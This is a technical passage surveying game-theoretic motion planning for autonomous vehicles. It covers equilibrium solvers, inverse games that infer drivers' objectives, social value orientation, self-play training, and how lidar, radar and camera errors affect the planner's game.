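*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) dealt with the first of these problems by treating the equilibrium as the solution to a large set of equations. At an equilibrium, the slope of each player's cost with respect to its own controls is zero, the condition that gave the two best-response equations in the crossing game. ALGAMES writes such an equation for every control at every time step and adds the equations of motion. It solves them all with Newton's method, which replaces the equations with linear approximations near the current guess, solves those to get the next guess, and repeats. The crossing equations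 are already linear, so one iteration would solve them.

ALGAMES enforces each rule, such as "stay 2 metres apart", with a penalty and a Lagrange multiplier, which is a separate adjustable weight on breaking that rule. After each round of Newton's method, the solver raises the multiplier for every rule that the paths still break and makes all the penalties ten times heavier. The same starting settings worked in every test. The iterative linear-quadratic method used a fixed penalty, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to raise tenfold in some intersection tests to satisfy the constraints. The higher penalty made the method slower.

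The Lagrange multiplier also determines how much each car adjusts to make room. Suppose the crossing game had a strict rule that *a* + *b* must be at least 2, and each player minimised only the square of its own adjustment. Any split that adds up to 2 is then a generalised Nash equilibrium, since neither player can adjust less without breaking the rule. ALGAMES uses the same multiplier for both players, which here means 2*a* = 2*b*, so each adjusts by 1 second.

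Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret this as a kind of fairness, but the split depends on the units used for each cost. If the designer writes A's cost as 2*a*² instead of *a*², A's preferences stay the same, yet A now adjusts by 0.67 seconds and B by 1.33.

They timed both solvers on games with a 5-second horizon, averaging over 100 runs:

| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES (ms) | Iterative linear-quadratic (ms) |
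|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 | 362 |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 | 1,905 |

With three players, a 3-second horizon and warm starts, ALGAMES updated its plan in 14 milliseconds on average. But the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so some updates must have taken far longer, and a car's planner has to finish every update on time.

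In a simulated merge onto a crowded highway, a planner that predicted constant speeds for the other cars froze in 85% of runs, while ALGAMES merged into one of the two intended gaps in 96%.

### Solve times in 2026

Newer solvers can handle more vehicles. *PDO-Split* (2026) describes a race between eight miniature cars on a tight track, in which the solver found each joint plan in under 200 milliseconds. The solver took longer in simulated benchmarks, where the cars started closer together. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports typical times of under 130 milliseconds for four miniature cars. These times allow roughly five to eight plans a second, with a simpler controller steering each car along its path between plans. In the eight-car race, one solver planned for all the cars, so the race did not test what happens when a driver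 departs from the joint plan.

A planner can also save time by stopping the solver before it finishes. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, spread the steps of Newton's method over successive planning cycles, so the solver keeps improving its answer while the car is moving. They tested this on a simulated intersection.

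To make sure an equilibrium exists, some planners use potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentives. The crossing game is a potential game, and minimising *a*² + *b*² + 4(2 − *a* − *b*)² gives its Nash equilibrium directly, because changing *a* changes this function by the same amount as it changes A's cost, and the same is true of *b* and B's cost. Many driving games have no such function unless the designer chooses the costs to ensure one exists.

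Detailed games can still take seconds to solve. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), average solve times rise from 1.9 seconds for two vehicles to 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four. These times, from unoptimised code, are acceptable for a traffic simulator but too long for a car planning as it drives.

### The starting guess can decide who goes first

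The solvers described above look for a local equilibrium, in which no player gains by making a *small* change to its own path. Going second through a gap can be a local equilibrium even if going first is also an equilibrium, because no small change turns one into the other.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway, and showed how much the starting guess matters by running the solver from 500 random ones. Nearly all the results fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. Six runs failed to converge and had to be replaced. In five runs, people passed within half a metre of each other, although the designers had asked for a metre.

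ALGAMES behaved similarly. From 20 random starts on one merging problem, it found two solutions, one with the merging car going first and one with it going second. It usually settles on the equilibrium nearest its starting guess. With warm starts, this makes the car less likely to switch back and forth between two plans. But the starting guess may then determine who goes first, and by default ALGAMES starts by assuming that nobody steers, brakes or accelerates. In that guess, a faster car can pass straight through a slower one, and occasionally the solver cannot find a solution that keeps them apart. It failed in 5 of 1,000 merging problems, typically for this reason.

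Le Cleac'h and colleagues also gave two simulated cars very different starting guesses and let each plan for itself. In a third of the 100 runs, the cars' initial plans predicted different outcomes. For example, each car planned to let the other go first. After repeated replanning, the mismatch remained in only two runs. This is encouraging, but both cars were running the same solver, which would not be true of a car and a human driver.

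Researchers can check whether a result is an equilibrium of the model. A slope of zero can mark a maximum as well as a minimum of the quantity a player is trying to minimize, so *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* adds a test of curvature. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* measures how much each player could reduce that quantity by changing only its own path. In solutions that converged, 93% to 94% of players could not reduce it by more than 1%, compared with 58% to 60% when the program planned each driver's path separately. Neither check shows which of several equilibria the people nearby expect.

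### Small games over whole manoeuvres

A planner can avoid depending on a starting guess by comparing a few very different manoeuvres instead of adjusting one path. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) describes a merging planner built around a table like the one for the game of chicken, but with numbers computed by simulation.

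The self-driving car chooses among sequences of decisions, one per second for 5 seconds. At each step, it can stay in its lane, aim for the gap ahead of or behind a particular vehicle, or move towards the lane marking to see how that vehicle responds. Simple rules remove sequences that no normal driver would consider. The driver behind the chosen gap can assert or yield, and everyone else follows the car in front.

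For each pair of options, the planner simulates all the vehicles with the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula. To represent yielding, it changes how far away the merging car appears to the driver behind. If a car 10 metres ahead and half a lane to the side counts as 20 metres ahead, the driver barely reacts, but if it counts as 10 metres ahead, the driver slows down. The planner then scores the simulated paths for safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the lane, and checks every cell of the table for equilibria.

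If the planner finds several Nash equilibria, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for everyone. If it finds none that avoids randomised choices, it uses the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the self-driving car is the follower. It also uses the other driver's movements to adjust the cost table towards the option that driver seems more likely to choose. A second planner then smooths the chosen path and prepares branches for more than one equilibrium.

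The simulations take about 10.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and the smoothing takes about 1 more. In 100 four-second merging scenes from recorded traffic, where the other vehicles could not react to the car, the planner had no collisions and the iterative linear-quadratic method had five. When simulated vehicles could react, the planner had none and the other method had one. The planner is fast because it assumes that only one driver at a time negotiates with the car and that this driver never changes their mind within a simulation.

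### Best responses over learned forecasts

Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can forecast more varied movements than a car-following formula can, but planners have mostly used these forecasts only to discard unsafe plans. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts such a network inside a game. Its method, BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), uses an older technique in which players take turns improving their strategies while the others' strategies stay fixed. In the crossing game, A would start with a delay of 1.6 seconds, B would respond with an advance of 0.32, A would cut its delay to 1.34, and so on until the delay and the advance both reached 0.89.

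BIBeR gives each vehicle a fixed set of 4-second paths and changes only how likely each path is. A network called LAformer supplies five paths, each with a probability, for every surrounding vehicle. An existing planner called SPDM supplies 128 paths for the ego vehicle, all equally likely at first. The program checks every pair of paths for collisions and near misses, and scores the ego vehicle's paths for progress and comfort. It needs to do this only once, because the paths never change.

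Then the vehicles take turns, with the ego vehicle going first. Each one updates the weight of every path in its set:

new weight = old weight × e^(*cR*).

Here *R* is the path's reward, given the current weights of the other vehicles' paths, and *c* is a confidence level between 0 and 1. A path's new probability is its weight times its original probability, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its most probable path until the next plan.

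For example, suppose that the ego vehicle's only path is a merge, and that the network gives the driver behind a 70% chance of holding speed and a 30% chance of slowing. Holding speed would cause a collision, which has a penalty of 1.5. With *c* = 1, one round multiplies the weight of holding speed by e^(−1.5), or 0.22, which raises the probability of slowing from 30% to 66%. A second round raises it to 90%. With *c* = 0.2, the first round raises it only to 37%.

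At each moment, the program updates the confidence level *c* with Bayes' rule by comparing the driver's position with two earlier predictions, one from BIBeR and one from the network alone. If *c* starts at 0.5 and the observed position is twice as likely under the network's prediction as under BIBeR's, *c* falls to 0.33, then to 0.2 if the same thing happens again. A driver who keeps failing to yield therefore moves BIBeR back towards predict-then-plan, although ten rounds at *c* = 0.2 would still raise the probability of slowing in this example to 90%.

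BIBeR's game also favours the ego vehicle. Only that vehicle earns a reward for progress, so only the network's original probabilities keep the other drivers in the game moving. When Distelzweig and colleagues made the ego vehicle take its turn last, it adapted to the others much more and its scores dropped significantly.

The main test used 30 difficult lane changes among simulated vehicles controlled by a network trained on human driving. BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100, which the paper reports as an 11% improvement over the 63.4 scored by SPDM, a planner that chooses from the same kind of candidate paths but predicts that other vehicles will hold their speed. The gain came mostly from safer margins, as BIBeR scored 87 for time to collision and SPDM scored 67. BIBeR scored slightly lower on progress, and its comfort score was 73, compared with 93 for SPDM. On two sets of more routine driving,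 BIBeR scored 1 to 3 points lower than SPDM, so modelling the interaction between vehicles helped mainly in scenes with a lot of interaction.

GameFormer, a 2023 system, builds the game into its forecasting network. It forecasts all vehicles together, and each level of the network revises their paths in response to those predicted by the previous level. It scored 38.0 on the same lane changes. Replacing LAformer with GameFormer's forecasting network also lowered BIBeR's scores in other tests. Distelzweig and colleagues think this is because a joint forecast already fixes who yields, leaving the game few outcomes to choose between.

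BIBeR is not yet fast enough to make ten plans a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per plan. It took 257 milliseconds with ten rounds and 189 with two, which scored almost as well. Even with no rounds it took 172 milliseconds, so most of the time is spent outside the rounds. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a version in a faster programming language to run within the limit.

### Learning the game before the drive

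Self-play does nearly all the computing before the drive. Copies of one driving program share a simulated road, and reinforcement learning improves the program as they interact. The copies may end up close to a Nash equilibrium, but training does not prove that they have. On the road, the car runs the trained program on its current observations without solving a game.

According to *SPACeR* (2025), GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) showed that very large amounts of self-play can produce robust driving. Simulators of this kind run hundreds of thousands of steps per second. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to camera images. It first trains a program that receives exact scene data, then teaches a second program to copy the first from images alone.

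The chief weakness of self-play is that a program can learn to drive very well among its own copies and still drive badly among people. If the other cars in training always make room, it may not learn what to do when someone doesn't. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. In specially built tests, the programs got through intersections without collisions. On standard benchmarks they did worse than GIGAFLOW, partly because they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

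In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), training on more maps and adding a little human driving data each reduced collisions. Programs trained on 100 maps without human examples collided in 34.6% of tests among vehicles using the intelligent driver model. Training on 50,000 maps instead lowered the rate to 7.6%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 100-map training lowered the 100-map rate to 22.4%, but adding three hours lowered it only to 25.5%.

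## Working out what another driver wants from how they move

A planner can solve a game only if it has a cost function for every player. The designer writes the self-driving car's cost function but can't know in advance how much another driver minds being late or which way they intend to turn. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner used the same weights for every driver. Many later planners estimate the objectives of individual people nearby, often from only a second or two of movement.

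### Solving the game in reverse

An inverse game is the problem of working out players' objectives from their observed behaviour. The crossing game gives a small example. Suppose the planner in car A does not know how much B's driver cares about the gap, so it writes B's cost as

*b*² + *w*(2 − *a* − *b*)²,

with an unknown weight *w* where there used to be a 4. In the Nash equilibrium, B now arrives 2*w*/(5 + *w*) seconds early. That is 0.89 seconds if *w* = 4, as before, but only 0.33 if *w* = 1. If B's driver gains 0.33 seconds, the planner concludes that *w* = 1 and that this driver will tolerate a shorter gap than most.

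In a real encounter, the measurements are noisy and some are missing. Hu and colleagues give the standard way of handling this, called maximum likelihood:

choose *θ*, *x* and *u* to maximise *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*), subject to (*x*, *u*) being an equilibrium of the game with parameters *θ*.

Here *y* is the measured motion, *x* and *u* are the states and controls over the whole encounter, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*) is the probability of getting those measurements if the players moved that way. If the measurement errors are normally distributed with the same spread throughout, this amounts to finding the equilibrium path with the smallest total squared distance from the measured positions.

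The solver starts with a guess at *θ*, computes the equilibrium and compares it with the measurements. It then works out how the equilibrium would shift if each parameter changed slightly, adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. Working out the shift takes fairly little computation. When a parameter changes, the paths must change just enough to keep the slope of each player's cost at zero, as an equilibrium requires, and this gives a set of linear equations. In the crossing game with *w* = 4, for instance, lowering *w* by 0.1 lowers B's advance by about 0.012 seconds.

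Most such methods fit a fixed set of parameters to a single recorded trajectory, and must be refitted when a driver's intentions change. Hu and colleagues instead trained neural networks on many recordings of human racing, so that the cost weights for overtaking, following and blocking change with the cars' positions. In simulated races, their method was safer and overtook more successfully than an existing inverse-game method.

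### When two intentions fit equally well

Maximum likelihood returns a single answer even when the data support several. Suppose an oncoming driver may go straight through an intersection or turn left across the ego vehicle's path. Until the driver begins to turn, both intentions would produce nearly the same movement. The solver may then return either one without indicating that the other fits about as well.

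The Bayesian form of the inverse game keeps both. It uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for every possible value of the parameters:

*p*(*θ* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*y*).

The prior, *p*(*θ*), is the probability of each intention before the car observes anything, and the posterior, *p*(*θ* | *y*), is the probability afterwards. If half of all drivers turn left here and the movement so far fits both intentions equally, the posterior is still 50% for each. If the driver then slows in a way that is four times as likely before a left turn, the probability of a left turn rises to 80%. A posterior with separate peaks for different intentions is called multimodal, and a planner can use it to prepare for each of them.

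Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, tested the difference in 1,500 simulated runs at an intersection. They counted a run as a collision if the cars came closer together than they ever did when the planner knew the other driver's true intention. The table gives collision rates for runs in which the other driver turned left.

| What the planner used | Other driver arrived first | Ego vehicle arrived first |
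|---|---|---|
| The full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Only the posterior's most probable intention | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The maximum-likelihood estimate | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A random draw from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The maximum-likelihood planner did hardly better than one that ignored the driver's movements and picked an intention at random. In one run, it chose "straight" before the other driver had entered the intersection, and the car began to cross. By the time the estimate changed to "left", the car could no longer avoid a collision. Using the full posterior had a small drawback, because it made the car needlessly cautious in a few runs where the other driver was going straight. The simulated drivers played exactly the kind of game that the planners assumed, so the test measures the harm from ambiguity but not any harm from a wrong model of people.

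Some ambiguity about what a driver wants lasts for the whole encounter. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars in a single lane, where the rear driver might prefer a low or a high speed. When the front car was slower than the rear driver wanted to go, the rear driver's movements did not reveal the preferred speed, and the posterior correctly kept a peak for each possibility.

Exact Bayesian inference is too slow for a moving car, and even approximate methods may have to solve the game for a large number of candidate parameters. Jain and colleagues solve the games during training instead. One neural network turns recent observations into a distribution over a short list of numbers, and another turns samples from that distribution into game parameters. During training, a game solver computes the equilibrium for those parameters, and the networks are adjusted until the equilibria match the recorded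 movements. Nobody has to label what the drivers intended. Training took about 14 hours, but the finished networks draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds without solving a game.

### Adding images to the evidence

When a car first comes into view, the planner has not yet tracked its movement, but a camera image may contain clues to what the driver wants. Jain and colleagues trained a second version of their system on images as well as trajectories and ran each version 500 times in the driving simulator CARLA.

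In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so the colour worked like a turn signal. In the runs where the other driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without them.

The other test used a weaker clue, the type of vehicle. One vehicle in five was a truck, and trucks could not turn left because of a height limit. Cars turned left half the time. Without an image, the chance of a left turn is 40%. Recognising a car raises it to 50%, and recognising a truck lowers it to zero. When a car did turn left, the collision rate was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without. About 200 of the 500 runs would have had a car turning left, so the difference is roughly two collisions.

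Images had a clearer effect on comfort. Without them, the self-driving car steered away from oncoming trucks that would not have crossed its path. However, the researchers planted both clues, and the images showed the other vehicle from directly above, a view a car's own cameras do not have.

### Social value orientation

Turning left or going straight is a matter of where a driver wants to go. Drivers with the same destination also differ in how much they care about other people. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle, *φ*, that weighs a person's own reward against someone else's:

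*g*₁ = cos(*φ*₁) *r*₁ + sin(*φ*₁) *r*₂.

Here *r*₁ is the driver's own reward, *r*₂ is the other person's, and the driver acts to make *g*₁ as large as possible.

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Braking to let it through costs the driver 2 seconds, while carrying on costs the car 6. With each lost second counted as −1, the formula gives:

| Orientation | Angle | *g*₁ for braking | *g*₁ for carrying on | Driver's choice |
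|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1.4 | 4.2 | Carry on |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 | 0 | Carry on |
| Prosocial | 45° | −1.4 | −4.2 | Brake |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | −6.0 | Brake |

The choice changes at about 18 degrees, where tan *φ* = 2/6. Even a driver who cares much more about their own time than a stranger's will brake if it saves the stranger enough time.

Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from recorded traffic, so on the road the car only has to estimate the angle. It computes the path the driver would take at each of several candidate angles and compares these with the path the driver actually takes. The likelihood of an angle is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between the two paths and *σ* sets how quickly the likelihood falls as that distance grows. If *σ* is 2 metres, and the prosocial path is 1 metre from the actual path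 and the egoistic path is 3 metres from it, the likelihood of the prosocial angle is about 2.7 times that of the egoistic one. If these are the only candidates and both were equally likely at the start, the probability that the driver is prosocial is 73%.

They tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline predicted each driver's path as if everyone else were an obstacle keeping to its lane. Modelling the merge as a game between purely egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared error by 5%. Adding the best fixed angle for each merge brought the reduction to 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge brought it to 25%, the paper's headline result. Most of that gain comes from the angle, not from the game itself. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction means the predictions were about 13% closer to the actual paths in metres.

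Psychologists treat social value orientation as a trait. In their studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic (egoistic). Estimates from highway driving were much less stable. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic at 2 seconds, when they left no room for the merging car, and prosocial at 5 seconds, when they dropped back. Once the other car was in the lane, the driver closed the gap and appeared egoistic again. Merging drivers were more competitive on average than drivers already in the lane, although most people regularly drive in both situations.

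*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reports something similar for real left turns across traffic. Drivers' apparent preferences depended on whether they were turning or going straight, and some seemed to act competitively to coordinate with the other driver. The angle therefore seems to describe a driver's current behavior more than their character. *SocialTraj* (2025), a forecasting system that uses the angle, assumes only that it stays consistent for a limited time.

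The angle is also hard to estimate before the cars start to affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver set to 80 degrees, the estimate was vague at first, settled near the true value once both cars needed the same space, and drifted away afterwards. A planner therefore gets its best estimate during the merge, when it has little time left to use it.

*Game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles*, from the University of Maryland Institute for Systems Research, describes a planner that estimates a driver's attitude to risk from how aggressively they drive.

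### How far ahead a driver looks

Two drivers with identical priorities may brake at different moments if one of them plans further ahead. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) models this with a discount factor *γ* for each player, which multiplies the cost at step *t* by *γ* to the power *t*. If *γ* = 1, every step in the planning period counts equally. If *γ* = 0.9 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, a cost one second ahead counts for 35% of its value, and a cost 2.5 seconds ahead for 7%. A driver with this discount factor will hardly react to a conflict until it is close.

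Armstrong and colleagues compared their method with an inverse game that fixed *γ* at 1 for everyone. They tested both on a simulation of two short-sighted delivery robots crossing an intersection diagonally, and on a drone recording of two pedestrians and two cars at an intersection in Aachen, Germany. Estimating *γ* reduced the trajectory error by more than 33% on average. Some improvement was likely, since an extra parameter makes it easier to fit the data. The Aachen recording also covers only a single encounter lasting about six and a half seconds.

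They also used the method in a planner for a simulated car turning left among three others. At each step, the planner estimated the other drivers' objectives and foresight from the last ten observations. The car stayed more than 6 metres from all the others in 50 runs. They did not test another planner for comparison.

The discount factor can be difficult to estimate. When the two robots had similar values above about 0.5, their paths were nearly the same whatever the exact values, so Armstrong and colleagues had to add a slight preference for values near 1. On the Aachen recording, some error remained even when they added no noise to the measurements. They attribute it to model mismatch, a difference between how people decide in the model and how they really do. A likely cause is that the model used open-loop strategies, which are fixed in advance, while people respond to what they see.

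### What each driver thinks the other wants

The inverse games above assume that the drivers know each other's objectives and that only the observer has to guess. In the crossing game, this assumption can lead to the wrong answer. B's driver gained 0.33 seconds, which implied *w* = 1. The same gain would result if B's driver had a weight of 4, like A, but wrongly thought that A's weight was 19. B's driver would then expect A to slow down by 1.58 seconds, so B would need to gain only 0.33. The two explanations predict different behavior. A driver with *w* = 1 will accept a short gap, whereas a driver who has misjudged A will probably speed up on noticing that A is not slowing down much.

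In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) try to infer each driver's objective and what that driver believes the others' objectives are. In their model, each driver uses these beliefs to compute an equilibrium and carries out their own part of it. The observer then looks for the objectives and beliefs that best explain the drivers' combined movements. This means finding four sets of parameters for two drivers and 16 for four drivers.

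The main example is a simulated lane change in which each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. Both hold back, and the cars drive along in deadlock. Someone using an ordinary inverse game to interpret this behavior would conclude that both drivers want to stay in their lanes. In 64 simulations with different degrees of misunderstanding, large errors often led to deadlock. Some drivers with moderate errors still changed lanes, but aggressively.

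At first, the new method also explained the deadlock wrongly, inferring that each driver believed the other was heading for the middle of the road. Once one car began to change lanes, the method quickly worked out what that car's driver had believed about the other. It never fully recovered the other driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected how anyone drove after the cars separated. Khan and colleagues prove that the problem can have several locally best solutions even in simple games, so a solver may settle on a wrong one. They have tested the method only on synthetic data, and they designed it for an outside observer, such as a city regulator studying traffic. They leave using it to plan a car's movements for future work.

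### Mistakes that look like preferences

Even a level-2 inverse game assumes that every driver plays an equilibrium perfectly, although they may have misunderstood the game. The inference needs this assumption to connect drivers' movements to their objectives. But the assumption also makes the reasoning circular, because when a driver behaves irrationally, the solver can adjust only their preferences and beliefs, so it finds unusual ones that make the behaviour look rational.

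Suppose an oncoming driver glances at a phone and slows down without intending to yield. The measured path matches the one predicted for a prosocial driver, so the estimated angle rises towards 45 degrees and the planner predicts that the driver will keep yielding. The self-driving car starts its left turn, but the driver then looks up and accelerates.

One remedy is quantal response, which Fisac and colleagues used, because a low *β* can account for random mistakes. But behaviour depends only on the product *βQ*, where *Q* is how good an action is for the player. A player with *β* = 0.3 has a 65% chance of choosing the better of two options when it is better by 2 points, the same chance as a player with *β* = 1 when it is better by 0.6 points. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that an observer cannot tell a very rational player with little at stake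 from a very irrational player with a lot at stake.

Virk and colleagues get around this by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If they choose a size twice too large, their estimate of how randomly people act also doubles, but the relative importance of the rewards is still right. They worked with abstract zero-sum games, not driving. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that infinitely many sets of rewards can fit the players' behavior if the players try too few of their options, even when an observer knows how rational they are. Road data also leave some driving weights undetermined.

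Another approach loosens the equilibrium condition. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) proposes adding up how much each player could have gained by acting differently, then choosing the parameters that minimise the total. This works better when behaviour is only close to an equilibrium. However, it still chooses the preferences that make people seem as rational as possible, so it would misread the driver with the phone in the same way.

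A designer can also give the model a separate parameter for a known human limitation. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict unfolds and do not claim that drivers solve games. For each of 819 recorded vehicles, they estimated a perception delay of up to 3 seconds along with the cost weights, so they can attribute a late reaction to slowness instead of indifference. Including the delay significantly improved the fit. The model has no parameter for misjudging another car's speed, so the delay or the weights would have to account for that mistake.

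## What the game needs from lidar, cameras and radar

Before a planner can solve a game or infer anyone's objectives, it needs a list of the players with their positions and speeds. In most of the studies described so far, this list was already available. Motion capture tracked the people around Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' robot, and a driving simulator has the exact position of every vehicle. A real car has to build the list from its own sensors, and a mistake in the list changes the game that the planner solves.

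### What each sensor supplies

Lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it measures distance directly and picks out an object's shape. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is much coarser, but the change in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching. Cameras record colour and fine detail, but software has to estimate distance from the image.

| Input | What it sets in the game | Best-placed sensor |
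|---|---|---|
| Who is present | The number of players | Lidar and cameras, with radar as a check |
| Position | The starting state | Lidar |
| Speed | The starting state | Radar for closing speed, lidar for sideways motion |
| Heading and size | The starting state and the limits on how close two players can get | Lidar |
| Lane | The lane-keeping cost and the routes open to a player | Cameras, with a map |
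| Indicators, brake lights, gestures | How likely each possible objective is | Cameras |
| Head direction and gaze | Whether a player is likely to react to the car | Cameras |

Radar measures only the part of a car's speed along the line of sight, which matters at intersections. It measures zero speed for a car crossing that line at right angles, however fast the car is going, and 71% of the true speed for a car moving at 45 degrees to the line.

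Lidar can fill in the rest by comparing successive positions, but this takes time. If each position has a random error of about 10 centimetres, two readings a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is typically off by 1.4 metres per second. Readings a full second apart reduce the error to 0.14 metres per second, but they give an average over that second, which lags behind the car's current speed if the driver has just braked. Brake lights show the change sooner because they come on at once, while a car slowing at 2 metres per second squared takes half a second to lose 1 metre per second.

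Indicators and brake lights help the planner infer what a driver wants, as in the tests where Jain and colleagues used colour to represent a turn signal.

### Cars with and without lidar

Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in August 2024 that its sixth-generation system had 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Tesla relies on cameras. It began leaving radar out of new cars in North America in 2021, and has advertised a range of up to 250 metres for a set of eight cameras. Both ranges describe how far away the sensors can detect an object. A game also needs the object's distance and speed as inputs.

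Distance is harder to estimate from a camera image when the car is farther away. On a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 69 pixels at 100 metres, so misjudging its width by one pixel puts the distance off by about 1.5 metres. At 200 metres the car covers 34 pixels, and the same mistake causes an error of almost 6 metres. Software can reduce these errors by averaging over frames and using other cues, such as where the tyres meet the road. Lidar's distance error, by contrast, grows little with range.

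Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared lidar with cameras in simulated traffic. They tested five systems that pool data from several vehicles and can run on either sensor. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding every vehicle without false alarms. The systems scored 0.87 to 0.96 with lidar and 0.49 to 0.73 with cameras. The most common camera error was a misplaced vehicle that remained misplaced after the data were pooled. This happened 2.8 to 4.1 times per frame, compared with at most 0.4 times for lidar. These were research networks, so the scores do not carry over to a commercial camera system, but we would expect misplaced vehicles from the pixel arithmetic.

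### How far the car has to see

The required range depends on how long the manoeuvre takes. Imagine a self-driving car waiting to turn left while an oncoming car approaches at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The turn takes 6 seconds. The planner needs about 1.5 seconds of observation to judge what the driver intends, and another 0.5 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the car's first movement. During that time the oncoming car covers

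25 × (6 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 200 metres.

On a 50 km/h street the same turn needs 111 metres. Overtaking on a two-lane road needs more, because the speeds of the overtaking car and the oncoming car add up. If both travel at 20 metres per second and the manoeuvre takes 7.5 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by 300 metres.

A car with a shorter sensor range can still make the turn, but only if the oncoming driver brakes. If its sensors first detect the oncoming car at 150 metres, that car will be 100 metres away when the turn begins, and 4 seconds from the crossing point. To arrive after the 6-second turn ends, the driver must brake at 2.8 metres per second squared throughout, slowing from 90 km/h to 30. A planner that models drivers as yielding may treat this as an acceptable equilibrium, whereas a predict-then-plan car with the same sensors would have waited.

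### How a speed error reaches the equilibrium

A car 100 metres away at 20 metres per second will arrive in 5 seconds. If the sensors report 19 metres per second, the planner expects it in 5.26 seconds, which is 0.26 seconds too late. For small errors, the shift is roughly

distance × speed error / speed².

In this case, a 1-metre error in position shifts the arrival time by only 0.05 seconds, about a fifth as much as a 1 metre per second error in speed. The same speed error matters more in slow traffic, shifting the arrival time by 1.1 seconds at 10 metres per second.

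In the crossing game, car A plans to delay its arrival by 0.89 seconds and expects car B to speed up and gain 0.89 seconds, for a gap of 1.78 seconds. If B is really 0.26 seconds later than A's planner estimates, and B's driver gains exactly the expected 0.89 seconds, the gap shrinks to 1.52 seconds. If B's driver instead sees the actual timing and makes the best response to A's delay, B gains 1.10 seconds and the gap is 1.73 seconds. The other driver can therefore make up for most of a sensor error, as long as that driver responds the way the game assumes.

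The same error is more dangerous when it affects which car goes first. Suppose both cars give priority to whichever would arrive earlier, and B is 0.1 seconds ahead. An error of 0.26 seconds is enough for A's planner to calculate that A is 0.16 seconds ahead. Both cars then plan to go first, which in the game of chicken is the outcome where they crash.

Speed errors also distort the estimate of what a driver wants. In the inverse version of the crossing game, an advance of 0.33 seconds implied that B's driver put a weight of 1 on keeping a proper gap. With an error of 0.26 seconds in either direction, the inferred weight could range from 0.2 to 2.1. A 5% measurement error might therefore lead the planner to mistake an ordinary driver for a reckless or unusually careful one.

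### Missed players, lost tracks and late data

If the sensors miss a road user, that player is left out of the game, and the planner has no reason to keep clear of them. A predict-then-plan car has the same problem, but in a game-based planner the missing player also affects how the planner interprets everyone else's behavior. If an oncoming driver brakes for a pedestrian the car has not detected, the planner can attribute the braking only to players it has detected, so it is likely to infer that the driver is yielding to the car.

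Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, simulated three players, one of them hidden from the observer. They compared an ordinary inverse game, which assumed only two players, with one that included the third and inferred its path from how the other two moved. Over 20 sets of observations at each of 11 noise levels, the three-player version recovered the hidden player's path. It also estimated the visible players' objectives and movements better, because it could attribute their swerves to the hidden player rather than to their own objectives. However, the method has to be given the number of hidden players, and the simulated players were at an equilibrium, which drivers on a road may not be.

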